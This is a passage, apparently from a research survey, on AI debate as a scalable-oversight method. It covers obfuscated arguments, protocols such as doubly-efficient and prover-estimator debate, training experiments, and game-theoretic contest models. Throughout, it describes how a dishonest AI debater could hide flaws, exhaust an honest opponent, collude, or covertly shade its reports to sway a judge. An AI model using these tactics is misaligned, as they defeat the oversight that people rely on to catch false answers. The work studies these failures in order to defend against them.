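The logic example proves that a flaw can be arbitrarily hard to find when there is a steady supply of propositions that neither debater can settle. Whether real questions have such a supply is an empirical matter, and most of the evidence comes from one group's work on one kind of puzzle.

The authors relied on their own judgment that the flaws in their physics arguments were hard to find. When a reader asked, they said they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts. A fresh expert might have found some of the flaws quickly. The authors also warned that such a test could understate the difficulty, since AI models may be better than people at constructing these arguments. They were less sure that the tactic added much in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater could already use evasion and ambiguity there.

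Barnes has since become more cautious, writing in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that it is plausible the recipe does not work for arbitrary claims. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence than with one long chain.

Others treat the problem as serious. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) claims that debate can stand in for a much longer process of human judgement, and calls obfuscated arguments the primary way this claim could fail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists them among the unsolved problems of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose protocol is meant to solve the problem, say that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in earlier experiments, but they are citing Barnes and Christiano's experiments, so this is not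 separate confirmation.

Later experiments do little to settle the question. Irving said in the same discussion that they were too underpowered to detect the problem. Many used questions about stories, where an honest debater who has read the text can usually refute a false claim by quoting it.

Software may offer a better example. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a programmer who submits all the logic for a task in one enormous function. It probably has many bugs, but a reviewer can't easily say where they are, and the programmer may not know either. Programmers can write code like that without following any special method, and a reviewer who says only that it must be wrong somewhere is in the same position as the honest debater.

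## Can a protocol be designed so that honesty is affordable?

If the rules require a critic to point to a specific mistake, a reviewer who knows that a huge function must contain a bug but can't find it will lose. Since 2023, a small group of theorists has tried to design protocols that let the honest side win with a manageable amount of work, even if its opponent has more computing power or makes arguments that are harder to check than to write.

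### What the theory counts as a cost

To prove how much work a protocol takes, the theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers short yes-or-no questions, such as whether one clause of a contract is clear. A long task is then a procedure of T steps, some of which are questions to the oracle. Checking a whole contract might take thousands of these questions, too many to ask a lawyer every time a model writes a draft.

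The debaters also consult the oracle, but they do it by predicting what a person would say. Only the judge's questions go to real people, so the theory counts the debaters' computing time separately from the judge's time and the number of human judgements.

A protocol must let an honest proposer win if the proposed answer is correct, and an honest critic win if it is wrong, whatever the opponent does. Honesty is "affordable" if the honest side can do this with limited computing power.

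Complexity theorists already knew how a weak verifier can check the work of a single, far more powerful prover. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that those methods need a mathematically exact definition of the task. The main theorems fail once the procedure includes a black box. Human judgement is a black box in this sense, because nobody can write it out as code, so their protocol uses two competing debaters instead of a single prover.

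### Halving a computation

Suppose the water company has 1,024 repair records from last winter and asks how many of the bursts were on a line the pump feeds. Going through the records is a computation of 1,024 steps, and the running count is its state after each step. The true total is 100, but a dishonest proposer says 600. In doubly-efficient debate, they proceed like this:

1. The proposer states the count after record 512.
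2. The critic says which half contains an error. If the stated count is wrong, the first half does, because it starts at zero and ends at a wrong number. If the stated count is right, the error is in the second half.
3. They repeat this with the half the critic chose.

After ten halvings, the judge reads the one remaining record, where the count goes from correct to wrong. A million records would take about twenty halvings.

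The prime-counting example from the original debate proposal uses the same technique, but there the honest debater may need enormous computing power to know which half is false. Here the critic reads each record once, keeps its own running count and compares ten numbers. Even unlimited computing power doesn't help a proposer defend a false total, because correct steps can't produce one.

The theorem covers any computation with T steps and S units of memory. Up to constant factors, the honest debater needs T log T time and the judge needs S log T. The number of human judgements is constant. These guarantees hold even if the opponent has unlimited computing time.

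The judge's time depends on memory because the judge has to read each intermediate state, which may include everything the debaters have established so far. Cross-examination removes this dependence. The proposer writes out the whole computation, the critic points to one step, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier lines it relies on.

### When people disagree

People don't all give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the proposer state, at each judgement, the probability that a person would say yes. Unless the critic objects, the protocol randomly picks yes with that probability and no otherwise, then moves on. If the critic objects, the debate ends and the judge asks many people that question to check whether the stated probability was about right.

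One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review must exclude studies with clear flaws in their methods. The proposer excludes one study and estimates that three in four people would see such a flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters look at that study, and the proposer wins if about three quarters of them see a clear flaw.

Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long procedure, so the theorem assumes a limit on their combined effect. If no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K × δ, for some number K. The honest debater's time then grows as K² × T log T, and the number of human judgements as K². The protocol therefore saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T, but K may be as large as T in a procedure where every step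 can change the result.

A constant number of judgements can still be very large. Under the published protocol with K = 1, the judge collects about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step, regardless of the task's length. A practical version would have to use much rougher estimates.

### The bill for writing everything down

Doubly-efficient debate prevents obfuscated arguments by making the proposer commit to every step. A dishonest debater who wants to hide a flaw among a million steps has to produce all million, so it cannot make a one-sentence claim that takes its opponent a year to answer. The amount of work the honest side must do depends on the length of the argument rather than on the opponent's resources.

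Honesty can still take a lot of work. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a model that writes a large change to a piece of software. To use the earlier protocol, the model would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The protocol can't be used for arguments that are too long to write out.

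### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate goes back to splitting claims without writing out the whole argument. The proposer becomes the prover, and the critic becomes the estimator. The estimator never has to say where the mistake is, only how likely each claim is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim.
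2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol compares the old probability with the one that the new estimates imply. The prover gains the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one.
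5. The prover picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimates.

If the estimator first gives a claim a probability of 20% and then gives its subclaims probabilities that together imply 60%, a prover that said "too low" gains 0.4 on average, before the protocol scales the reward. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose a dishonest prover presents 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Under the older rules, an honest critic has to guess and is wrong 99 times in 100. The estimator can instead give each step a 99% chance of being true and say that exactly one is false, and therefore that the conclusion is false. The prover now has to find a mistake in those numbers. If the prover picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when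 it is false, so on average it gains nothing.

An estimator that calls everything doubtful doesn't do well against an honest prover. If it assigns a 50% probability to a subclaim that the prover knows is true, the prover picks that subclaim and gains 0.5 when the human judge confirms it. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the critic learned to call every solution incomplete and faced no such penalty.

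### Why the argument has to be stable

An honest prover may also have a 100-step argument in which every step is true. The estimator can respond as before, giving each step a 99% chance of being true and claiming that one is false. The prover knows this is wrong, but whichever step it picks, the estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the estimator can deny a true conclusion with almost no penalty.

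Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such arguments with a stability condition. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρ times the highest probability of error among the subclaims, however the errors are correlated. In the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100, since a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

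Evidence that overlaps is more stable. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that more than half do. At least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

The 2025 preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found the error and later joined as authors. The July 2026 version introduced the current stability condition, which uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

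If an honest prover can answer all of its own subclaims and split them stably, the theorem guarantees it an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate of d rounds, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. This guaranteed reward falls sharply as ρ increases. Suppose each claim rests on three true subclaims, and the debate lasts ten rounds. If all three are necessary, ρ is 3 and the guaranteed reward is about 1/177,000. If any two are enough, ρ is 1.5 and the guaranteed reward is about 1/86. A very small reward would be hard to detect in training.

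This protocol also requires extra work from the honest prover, which must find spare evidence. In the software example, it needs enough tests that the code would still be likely to work if a few of them proved less than they seemed to. A prover that knows the right answer but has only a delicate argument for it will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true delicate arguments from false ones. For mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a proof, they suggest leaving the proofs to a checker such as Lean and debating only the less exact claims.

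### What "comparable" compute means

An honest estimator needs computing power, but not stability, to beat a dishonest prover. By the theorem, for any prover there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power than the prover and holds the prover's average reward close to what its correct answers earn. This moderate extra computation replaces the exponential disadvantage that obfuscated arguments created.

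The proof starts with an estimator that gives even odds on everything. Whenever the prover could use a pattern to tell the estimates from the truth, the estimator corrects for that pattern. Only a limited number of corrections can be needed, and together they make up the final estimator. Nobody can carry out this procedure, since finding the patterns requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows only that a suitable estimator exists, and training would have to find it.

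"Comparable" also understates the work required. The bound contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 1,536 for three subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. Consider the ten-round debate with three subclaims per round, any two of which are enough. To guarantee that the prover answers at least 95% of questions correctly, the bound is more than ten trillion consultations of the prover, multiplied by the length of the question, ignoring constant factors. The full argument has only 59,049 final claims, so checking all of them would take far less work.

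The proof gives only an upper bound, so a real estimator might need much less. But the theorem guarantees a saving only for much larger arguments with few subclaims in each round.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that the prover settles on a strategy before the estimator adapts to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. A company training a model this way would give more training to the side that looks for errors.

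### Reading 23 bits

In both protocols, the judge checks only the end of a path through the argument, so debaters can't win by tiring the judge. In their 2026 paper on debate query complexity, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how little the judge has to read. They count the bits of the question and the debate that the judge inspects, including any that tell the judge where to look.

The problem is described as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate. The critic gives the address of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge reads the address, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. A circuit with 2^20 gates, or about a million, needs an address of 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all, slightly less than three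 letters of ordinary computer text (24 bits).

The judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random which bits to read saves at most about three.

Because the judge's reading grows only logarithmically, a debater that makes its argument a thousand times longer adds only about ten bits to it.

The longer argument also gives the opponent a thousand times as much work, which the measure doesn't count. In the circuit example, the proposer writes more than a million values, and the critic may have to check them all to find one bad gate. For the hardest problems that debate can decide, the debaters may need exponentially long calculations before they can write anything. The paper assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and lists the case of limited power as an open problem. Its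 result therefore prevents a debater from wearing down the judge, but not from wearing down an honest opponent.

### Checking the evidence at random

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses the same stability condition as prover-estimator debate but removes the probabilities. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the critic shows that a few errors among the subclaims could overturn the conclusion too easily, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one until a person can check it.

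Suppose a research agent claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support its method. If it says that 50 of them do, one wrongly counted paper would reverse the majority, and the agent loses when the critic objects. If it says that 66 do and the majority claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrongly counted. The critic doesn't need to know which ones, because picking one of the 66 at random gives it at least a one in four chance of finding one.

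For other ways of combining evidence, the critic solves an optimisation problem to find the probability of picking each subclaim. As long as ρ is within the limit, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving from a false claim to a false subclaim. After d rounds, the critic exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

With ρ at 4 and five rounds, a wrong answer loses one debate in 1,024. An honest proposer with a stable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject an answer, and about 3,070 debates would expose a wrong one 95% of the time. Each debate ends with at most one human judgement. If every claim rested on 99 papers or subclaims, the full argument would have about 9.5 billion final claims. Writing it out in full and using doubly-efficient debate would reduce the human judgements to one, but would take the debaters billions of steps.

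This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in three ways that matter when the sides are unequal. It works on each question instead of only on average. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so the critic no longer has to adapt to a particular proposer. And the critic doesn't need computing power comparable to the proposer's, because it only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion. That is easy for a majority vote even with 99 papers, where the bound on the estimator's compute would contain a factor of 2^297.

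The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at every step, any method needs at least on the order of ρ^d human judgements, even with an honest critic helping the judge. Within this model, the result confirms what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020, that debate could establish only those arguments in which random checks would find any flaw.

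Such arguments may not need a debate. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a method from Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) can verify some computations with a single prover and no opponent, if errors in a small fraction of the human judgements wouldn't change the result. The method needs the whole computation in advance, whereas a debate can work out the subclaims as it goes.

### Twelve claims under the new rules

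Random checking lets the honest debater in the pump debate spend its sixty words on one claim instead of twelve. Suppose both sides agree at the start that the pump caused the bursts if more than half of the dishonest debater's twelve claims are true. The dishonest debater says that all twelve are true. If its conclusion is false, at least six of the claims must be false, so a claim picked at random is false at least half of the time. Adding 24 more claims would not help the dishonest debater, because at least half of the 36 would have to be false.

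The weak point is the agreement at the start, because all twelve claims could be true even if the pump didn't cause the bursts. For example, the bursts may have begun in the month the pump was switched on because the frost came that month. The theorem assumes that true answers to the subclaims always give the right answer to the question, and that people can easily verify this. Finding that most of the claims about the pump are true doesn't guarantee the right answer. For questions like this one, the sides would probably argue about the rule, and the protocol doesn't cover that argument.

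### Can models learn the honest strategy?

Training may not find an honest strategy, even when one exists that the debater has enough compute to carry out. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on QuALITY questions about long passages. Most of their experiments used a Llama model with one billion parameters for each role. Stronger models stood in for the human judge.

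The estimator was updated in every iteration using the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth. The prover was updated every fifth iteration and rewarded for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger models, with three and eight billion parameters, did no better. In one debate that Guan and Hou print, the prover's subclaims have little to do with the claims they are supposed to support, and the estimator gives odds near 50% at every level even though it has access to the passage.

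Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't translate into something models can learn by gradual adjustment. They call the failure structural, but their evidence doesn't establish that. Over the 100 iterations they planned for the smallest model, the prover would have received only about twenty updates. The prover stayed almost identical to the starting model, which looks more like training that never took effect than a flaw in the game. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among their limitations, and say they did not test obfuscated arguments.

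The experiment shows that, in practice, the prover must be able to split a claim into relevant parts, as the theory assumes. If it can't, the estimator has nothing sensible to estimate, and the rewards become noise. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator separately first and restricting subclaims to a few fixed types.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study the problem mathematically. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers.

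Under the usual scoring, the critic loses whenever the judge accepts the proposer's answer, so it always loses to an irrefutable argument. In the worst case, the proposer has such an argument every round, and a good strategy scores no better than a useless one. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which debaters trained to optimise only their worst-case score get at least a quarter of the answers wrong on average, however long they continue. If the critic instead minimises its regret, meaning the losses it could have avoided, the debaters make at most 1.5 mistakes in total on average.

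Even with this better scoring, debaters who oppose each other can do worse than debaters who cooperate. In another example, the proposer usually knows the right answer but has to guess which of two arguments will convince the judge. Since even the best proposer may lose half of those rounds, a proposer that also loses half the rounds on an easier question still counts as optimal in the worst case. Opposed debaters can therefore get half of the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The example is artificial, and in practice cooperating debaters might agree to deceive the judge, which an opponent is meant to prevent.

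Their most worrying result is about wrong verdicts. Suppose debaters who work together would make at most d mistakes while learning from a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d. In ordinary learning of this kind, where the learner sees the answers, k wrong labels eventually cause only about k mistakes. So if a debater can confuse the judge even occasionally, the damage to training may be several times larger than one would expect from the number of wrong verdicts.

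### Honest evidence with a hidden purpose

The protocols above try to ensure that the correct answer wins, but they let the debater choose which of the winning true arguments to make. In the pump debate, an honest debater could prove that frost burst the mains by citing only one contractor's repairs. Every statement would be true and the verdict would be right, but the judge would come away with a low opinion of that contractor.

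*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this freedom in the version of doubly-efficient debate for uncertain judgements. The judge accepts any stated probability that is close enough to the truth, so a debater can shade each probability slightly up or down to convey some other fact and still win.

Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. So a long debate gives a debater more opportunity to influence the judge on a side issue, even if it gives no advantage on the main question. Measuring judge accuracy would not detect this benefit of endurance. However, Holland and colleagues measure the information available in the debate, not whether a real judge would notice it or change their mind.

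They suggest checking for deviations that persist across rounds, since honest errors should tend to cancel out. This reduces how much a debater can distort its reports but gives the judge more work.

### When a resource advantage stops mattering

The theorems protect different participants, and only some of them protect the honest side from a richer opponent.

| Protocol and honest side | Opponent's computing power | What the honest side has to afford |
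|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, either side | Unlimited | Going through the whole argument about once |
| Prover-estimator debate, prover | Unlimited | Stable splits and correct answers to every subclaim |
| Prover-estimator debate, estimator | Limited | A multiple of the prover's computing power, which grows exponentially with the subclaims per round |
| Query complexity protocol, either side | Unlimited | No limit proved |
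| Instance-optimal protocol, proposer | Unlimited | Stable splits and correct answers to every subclaim |
| Instance-optimal protocol, critic | Unlimited | A sensitivity check and random choices, repeated about ρ^d times |

If an argument is short enough to write out and the honest side can go through it once, a dishonest debater provably gains nothing from extra computing power. For longer arguments, the proposer has to split its case so that a few errors cannot overturn it, and the critic has to check randomly chosen parts. An honest proposer also has to know whether its own subclaims are true. If the only argument for a correct answer is too long to write out and cannot be split this way, an honest proposer with limited computing power cannot win under any of these protocols.

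The judge also has to answer the final small question correctly, or at least as a typical group of people would, and base the verdict on that question alone. The results do not apply if the judge reads the whole debate and picks the side that seems to have made more points.

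## What do models of costly contests predict?

If a judge reads the whole debate and favours the side that seems to have made more points, effort helps a side win, and the same effort may be harder for one side than the other. Economists and biologists have models of such contests. In a war of attrition, both sides use up resources for as long as they continue, and the last to quit takes the prize. In an effort contest, each side decides how much effort to make, and more effort improves its chances without guaranteeing a win.

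These models weren't designed for AI debate, but they show how a cost advantage could help a side win. The prizes, costs and probabilities in the examples below are illustrative, so the results are not measurements of real debates.

### A contest that ends when someone quits

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (1988), Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson worked out all the game's equilibria for two sides that know each other's costs and prizes. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

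Suppose winning is worth 10 units of effort to each debater. Each round takes 4 units from the honest debater and 1 from the dishonest one, because a false claim takes less work to make than to refute. Either can quit at any moment, even partway through a round, and the other then wins.

If the honest debater continues for a brief moment, it pays 4 times the length of that moment. In return, it gets a small chance that its opponent quits, which would earn it 10. It will certainly continue if the expected gain is more than the cost, and certainly quit if the gain is less. It is willing to do either only if the two are equal:

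4 = 10 × (the dishonest debater's quitting rate)

The dishonest debater must therefore quit at a rate of 0.4 per round. The same calculation for the dishonest debater, whose cost is 1, gives the honest debater a quitting rate of 0.1. In general, each side quits at a rate equal to its opponent's cost divided by its opponent's prize. This is a mixed equilibrium, meaning that chance decides when each side quits.

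The dishonest debater quits at four times the honest debater's rate, so the honest debater wins 80% of the time. Perversely, the honest debater wins more often only because its cost of arguing is higher. It would win 90% of debates if that cost rose to 9, and only half if it fell to 1.

This happens because each debater's quitting rate in this equilibrium depends on its opponent's cost, not its own. The rate must be exactly what keeps the opponent undecided between quitting and continuing, and an opponent with high costs stays undecided only if the debater is likely to quit soon. The contest lasts two rounds on average, so the expected cost is 8 for the honest debater and 2 for the dishonest one. Their chances of winning the prize of 10 are 80% and 20%, so each side's expected winnings equal its expected cost and neither gains anything on average.

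### Why the cheaper side may win at once

The game also has equilibria in which nobody fights. If the honest debater expects its opponent to argue forever, it should quit immediately. The dishonest debater then wins without using any resources, because it never has to carry out its threat. In another equilibrium, the dishonest debater quits immediately because it expects the honest one to argue forever.

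In the equilibria between these extremes, one side quits at the start with some probability, and if it doesn't, both sides follow the quitting rates above. The honest debater wins 40% of debates if it quits at the start half of the time, and 90% if the dishonest debater does so instead. Depending on the equilibrium, the honest debater's chance of winning can be anything from 0 to 100%, so the basic model does not predict who wins.

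Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1986), in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, added a small chance that each player is following a fixed "irrational" strategy. Depending on those strategies, this may leave only one equilibrium, in which the weaker player (for example, the more impatient one) concedes immediately.

Suppose each debater has a 1% chance of being a type that never quits. The longer a debater continues, the more likely it is to be that type. In the mixed equilibrium, ordinary dishonest debaters quit so quickly that after about 11.5 rounds only the 1% that never quit would be left. Honest debaters quit more slowly and would take about 46 rounds to reach the same point.

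But both sides have to reach that point together, because a debater that knows its opponent will never quit should quit right away. The honest side can catch up only if most honest debaters quit at the very start, so that those who remain are much more likely to be stubborn. With equal prizes and an equal chance ε of being stubborn, the honest debater's probability of quitting at the start is

1 − ε^(1 − 1/k)

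where k is the honest debater's cost divided by the dishonest debater's. With k at 4 and ε at 1%, this is 97%, and the honest debater wins about 2.5% of debates instead of 80%. Even with ε at 10%, it quits at the start 82% of the time. A reputation for stubbornness could make up for higher costs, but it would have to be a strong one. Against an opponent with a 1% chance of being stubborn, the honest debater would need a chance of about 32% just to be on equal terms.

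Real debaters may also be unsure of each other's costs. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) modeled this uncertainty with two firms in a declining industry, each waiting for the other to leave. Neither firm knows the other's costs, and either might have costs low enough to stay profitable forever even with a competitor. Given that possibility, the model again has a single equilibrium.

*Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) models a contest in which one player looks stronger but may not be. Each player knows its own ratio of prize to cost, but only the probability distribution of the other's. The player who looks stronger is much more likely than the other to have a very high ratio. Myatt adds a small complication, such as a distant time limit or a slight chance that an attempt to quit fails. As that complication becomes negligible, the player who looks weaker almost always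 quits at once, even if its actual ratio is higher.

If lying usually takes less effort than refuting, an honest debater that happens to have an easy refutation would still give up, because its opponent expects it to be the weaker side. In one of Myatt's examples, however, the player with the lower average ratio counts as stronger because its ratio varies more and is occasionally very high. A dishonest debater that usually has to work hard, but sometimes finds a way to stall with almost no effort, could have the same advantage.

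Myatt cautions that the weaker side quits instantly only if the complication is extremely small. In a numerical example, one player's ratio averages 1, the other's averages 2/3, and the contest has a time limit of 10. If the second player's ratio is typical for its side, it has the higher ratio 37% of the time but wins only 15% of the time.

Costs may also change during a contest, as they would if the honest debater found a map of the water mains that made the rest of its case easy to explain. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) models contests in which costs change unpredictably and both players can see them. There is again only one equilibrium, but it includes real fights. Each player surrenders once conditions turn sufficiently against it, and both continue when conditions are in between. Players can also give up part of the prize, which can help a player if it reduces the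 opponent's incentive to fight by more than its own. The honest debater in the pump debate might similarly concede that the new pump runs at a higher pressure, leaving less to argue about.

### Deadlines and budgets

A deadline can also remove the perverse equilibrium. Hendricks and colleagues show that when the contest has a fixed end and the prize keeps its value, mixed equilibria usually exist only if the two sides are alike.

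Suppose the debate lasts at most 20 rounds, and the judge tosses a coin if neither side has quit. Reaching the end is then worth 5 to each side. Each round reduces the dishonest debater's payoff by 1, so it will not quit during the last five rounds. Each round reduces the honest debater's payoff by 4, so it is willing to wait for the coin toss only during the last 1.25 rounds.

After round 15, then, the honest debater quits, because its opponent will not quit and the coin toss is still too far away to be worth continuing for. The dishonest debater can foresee this, so it has no reason to quit shortly before round 15 either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the honest debater quits at the start.

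The result changes if the judge is good enough. Let p be the probability that the judge picks the correct side at the deadline. The honest debater is willing to hold out for the last 10p/4 rounds, and the dishonest one for the last 10(1 − p). The side willing to hold out longer wins without a fight, and this is the honest side if p is above 80%. In general, for the honest side to win, the odds of a correct verdict must be greater than the cost ratio.

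With a judge who would be right 75% of the time, the honest debater loses every debate with a 20-round limit, because it quits before the verdict. With the same judge and a limit of one and a half rounds, both sides would find it worth continuing to the end, and the honest debater would win 75% of debates.

A fixed budget similarly favours the side whose rounds cost less. If each debater has 40 to spend, the honest one can pay for ten rounds and the dishonest one for forty. The honest debater is certain to run out first, so it should quit at once and save its money. It would need four times its opponent's budget to last as long.

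That reasoning assumes that a debater can keep any budget it doesn't use. If unused budget is worthless, as with a word or token limit, neither side has reason to quit early. The honest debater can then argue for only ten rounds, and the dishonest debater continues unopposed for the remaining thirty.

### When effort improves the odds

In most debates a side can lose without having quit, and effort affects the verdict without deciding it. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed a formula for lawsuits in which success depends on the defendant's true degree of fault and on how hard each side works. Economists call a formula of this type a contest success function. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, give it in a general form. For a debate in which the honest side puts in effort x and the dishonest side y, it becomes

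P = t·xᵐ / (t·xᵐ + yᵐ)

P is the honest debater's chance of winning. The truth weight t is the odds in the honest debater's favour when both sides work equally hard, so at t = 3 it wins 75% of the time. The effort sensitivity m is how much effort affects the verdict. At m = 0 the verdict depends only on the truth, and at m = 1 doubling one side's effort doubles that side's odds of winning.

Suppose both debaters value the prize at V and choose their effort at the same time. A small increase in x raises P by m·P(1 − P)/x for each unit of effort. The honest debater should therefore keep adding effort until the value of that increase equals its cost per unit, c:

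V·m·P(1 − P)/x = c, or c·x = V·m·P(1 − P)

For the dishonest debater, the calculation gives the same right-hand side. Both debaters therefore spend the same total amount, and if effort costs the honest debater k times as much, it gets 1/k as much effort for its money. Putting x/y = 1/k into the formula gives

P = t / (t + kᵐ)

The table shows the honest debater's chance of winning when t is 3.

| Cost ratio k | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.5 |
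|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | no fixed solution |
| 3 | 63% | 50% | 37% |
| 9 | 50% | 25% | no fixed solution |

The honest debater is more likely to win if the truth weight t is greater than kᵐ. When m is 1, a truth weight of 3 exactly offsets effort that costs three times as much. With the same m and truth weight, but costs of 4 and 1 as in the war of attrition, the honest debater wins 43% of the time. This is between the war of attrition's two results, which are an 80% chance of winning in the mixed equilibrium and near-certain defeat when there is a little uncertainty.

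The entries without a number are cases where no equilibrium with fixed amounts of effort exists, because at least one side would do better making no effort than making the effort the formula requires. Such an equilibrium exists only if m times the favourite's chance of winning is no more than 1. This always holds when m is 1 or less. When m is 1.5, it holds only if neither side's chance is above two thirds. When the condition fails, the debaters would have to randomise how much effort they put in.

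When the costs are equal, k is 1 and effort does not affect the odds. With t = 3, m = 1 and a prize of 10, each side spends 1.9 and the honest side still wins 75% of the time. Hirshleifer and Osborne judge outcomes by whether the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault and by how little the two sides spend in total. Equal costs would meet the first criterion but not the second.

### A judge who counts arguments

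The formula also follows from a simple model of how a judge decides. In Katz (1988), *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, the judge adds up each side's arguments, gives one side a head start for the merits of its case, and picks the side with the larger total after some random error. If the number of arguments grows with the logarithm of spending, and the errors follow the standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the result is the same contest success function. A truth weight of 3 then corresponds to a head start of about 1.1 arguments.

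Katz points out that a side can have the better merits and still be less likely to win once both sides have chosen their spending, as happens to the honest debater when k is 9 and m is 1. In the model, as in the earlier example of an overloaded judge, confusing the judge helps whichever side is losing. If the judge's random errors double in size, a 25% chance of winning, like the honest debater's in this case, rises to 37%, and a 75% chance falls to 63%.

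Both sides spend most when their chances are equal, because one more argument is more likely to change the verdict in a close case. Katz uses this to explain why the underdog cuts back when the favourite spends more, since the favourite's extra spending makes the case less close. By the same reasoning, extra spending by the underdog makes the case closer, so the favourite spends more too.

This matters if one debater has to commit first. With t = 3, m = 1 and equal costs, the honest debater is the favourite and wins 75% of the time when both sides choose at once. If the dishonest debater commits first, it holds back to avoid provoking the favourite, and the honest debater wins 83% of the time. If the honest debater commits first, it always wins, because it can spend just enough to make any reply pointless. When k is 9, the dishonest debater is the favourite. The honest debater then wins 25%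 of the time when both choose at once, 17% if it commits first, and never if the dishonest debater commits first.

In this model, taking turns helps the favourite, whoever goes first. The last-mover advantage in Wells and colleagues' experiment had a different source, because their critic gained from making an attack that nobody could answer. The effort model leaves out the content of the arguments.

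### Can weak arguments backfire?

Under the formula above, enough effort can overcome any truth weight. In the pump debate, with t = 3 and m = 1, the honest debater's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 9% if the dishonest debater made 120 claims instead of 12 and the honest debater still answered four.

Osório and Luppi object that even unlimited argument may not guarantee a win in court, because the other side can exploit weak arguments. In their model, a fraction a of the honest side's argument is solid and the rest helps its opponent. For the dishonest side, the solid fraction is b. Both are more than half, and the honest side's chance of winning is

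P = (a·x + (1 − b)·y) / (x + y)

Suppose that a is 0.9 and b is 0.6. The honest debater's chance of winning then stays between 40% and 90%. It is 52.5% against twelve claims and 42% against 120. If both sides choose their effort to suit their costs, the honest debater wins 65% of the time at a cost ratio of 1, 52.5% at 3 and 45% at 9. A large cost disadvantage lowers the honest debater's chance much less than in the earlier table.

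The appropriate formula depends on whether anyone exploits the weak claims. In Osório and Luppi's model, the honest side gets credit for them without doing any extra work. In the pump debate, the invented connection with the recall counts against the dishonest debater only if the honest one spends sixty words explaining it or the judge notices it unaided. A claim that neither the honest debater nor the judge can check still adds to the dishonest debater's total.

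### Rounds that expose a lie

The basic war of attrition and the effort contest both leave out the possibility that a single round settles the question. If each round has an independent 5% chance of exposing a lie, the lie goes unexposed through 10 rounds 60% of the time, through 20 rounds 36% of the time and through 50 rounds 8% of the time. A patient judge would then help the honest side, provided that side has the resources to keep debating.

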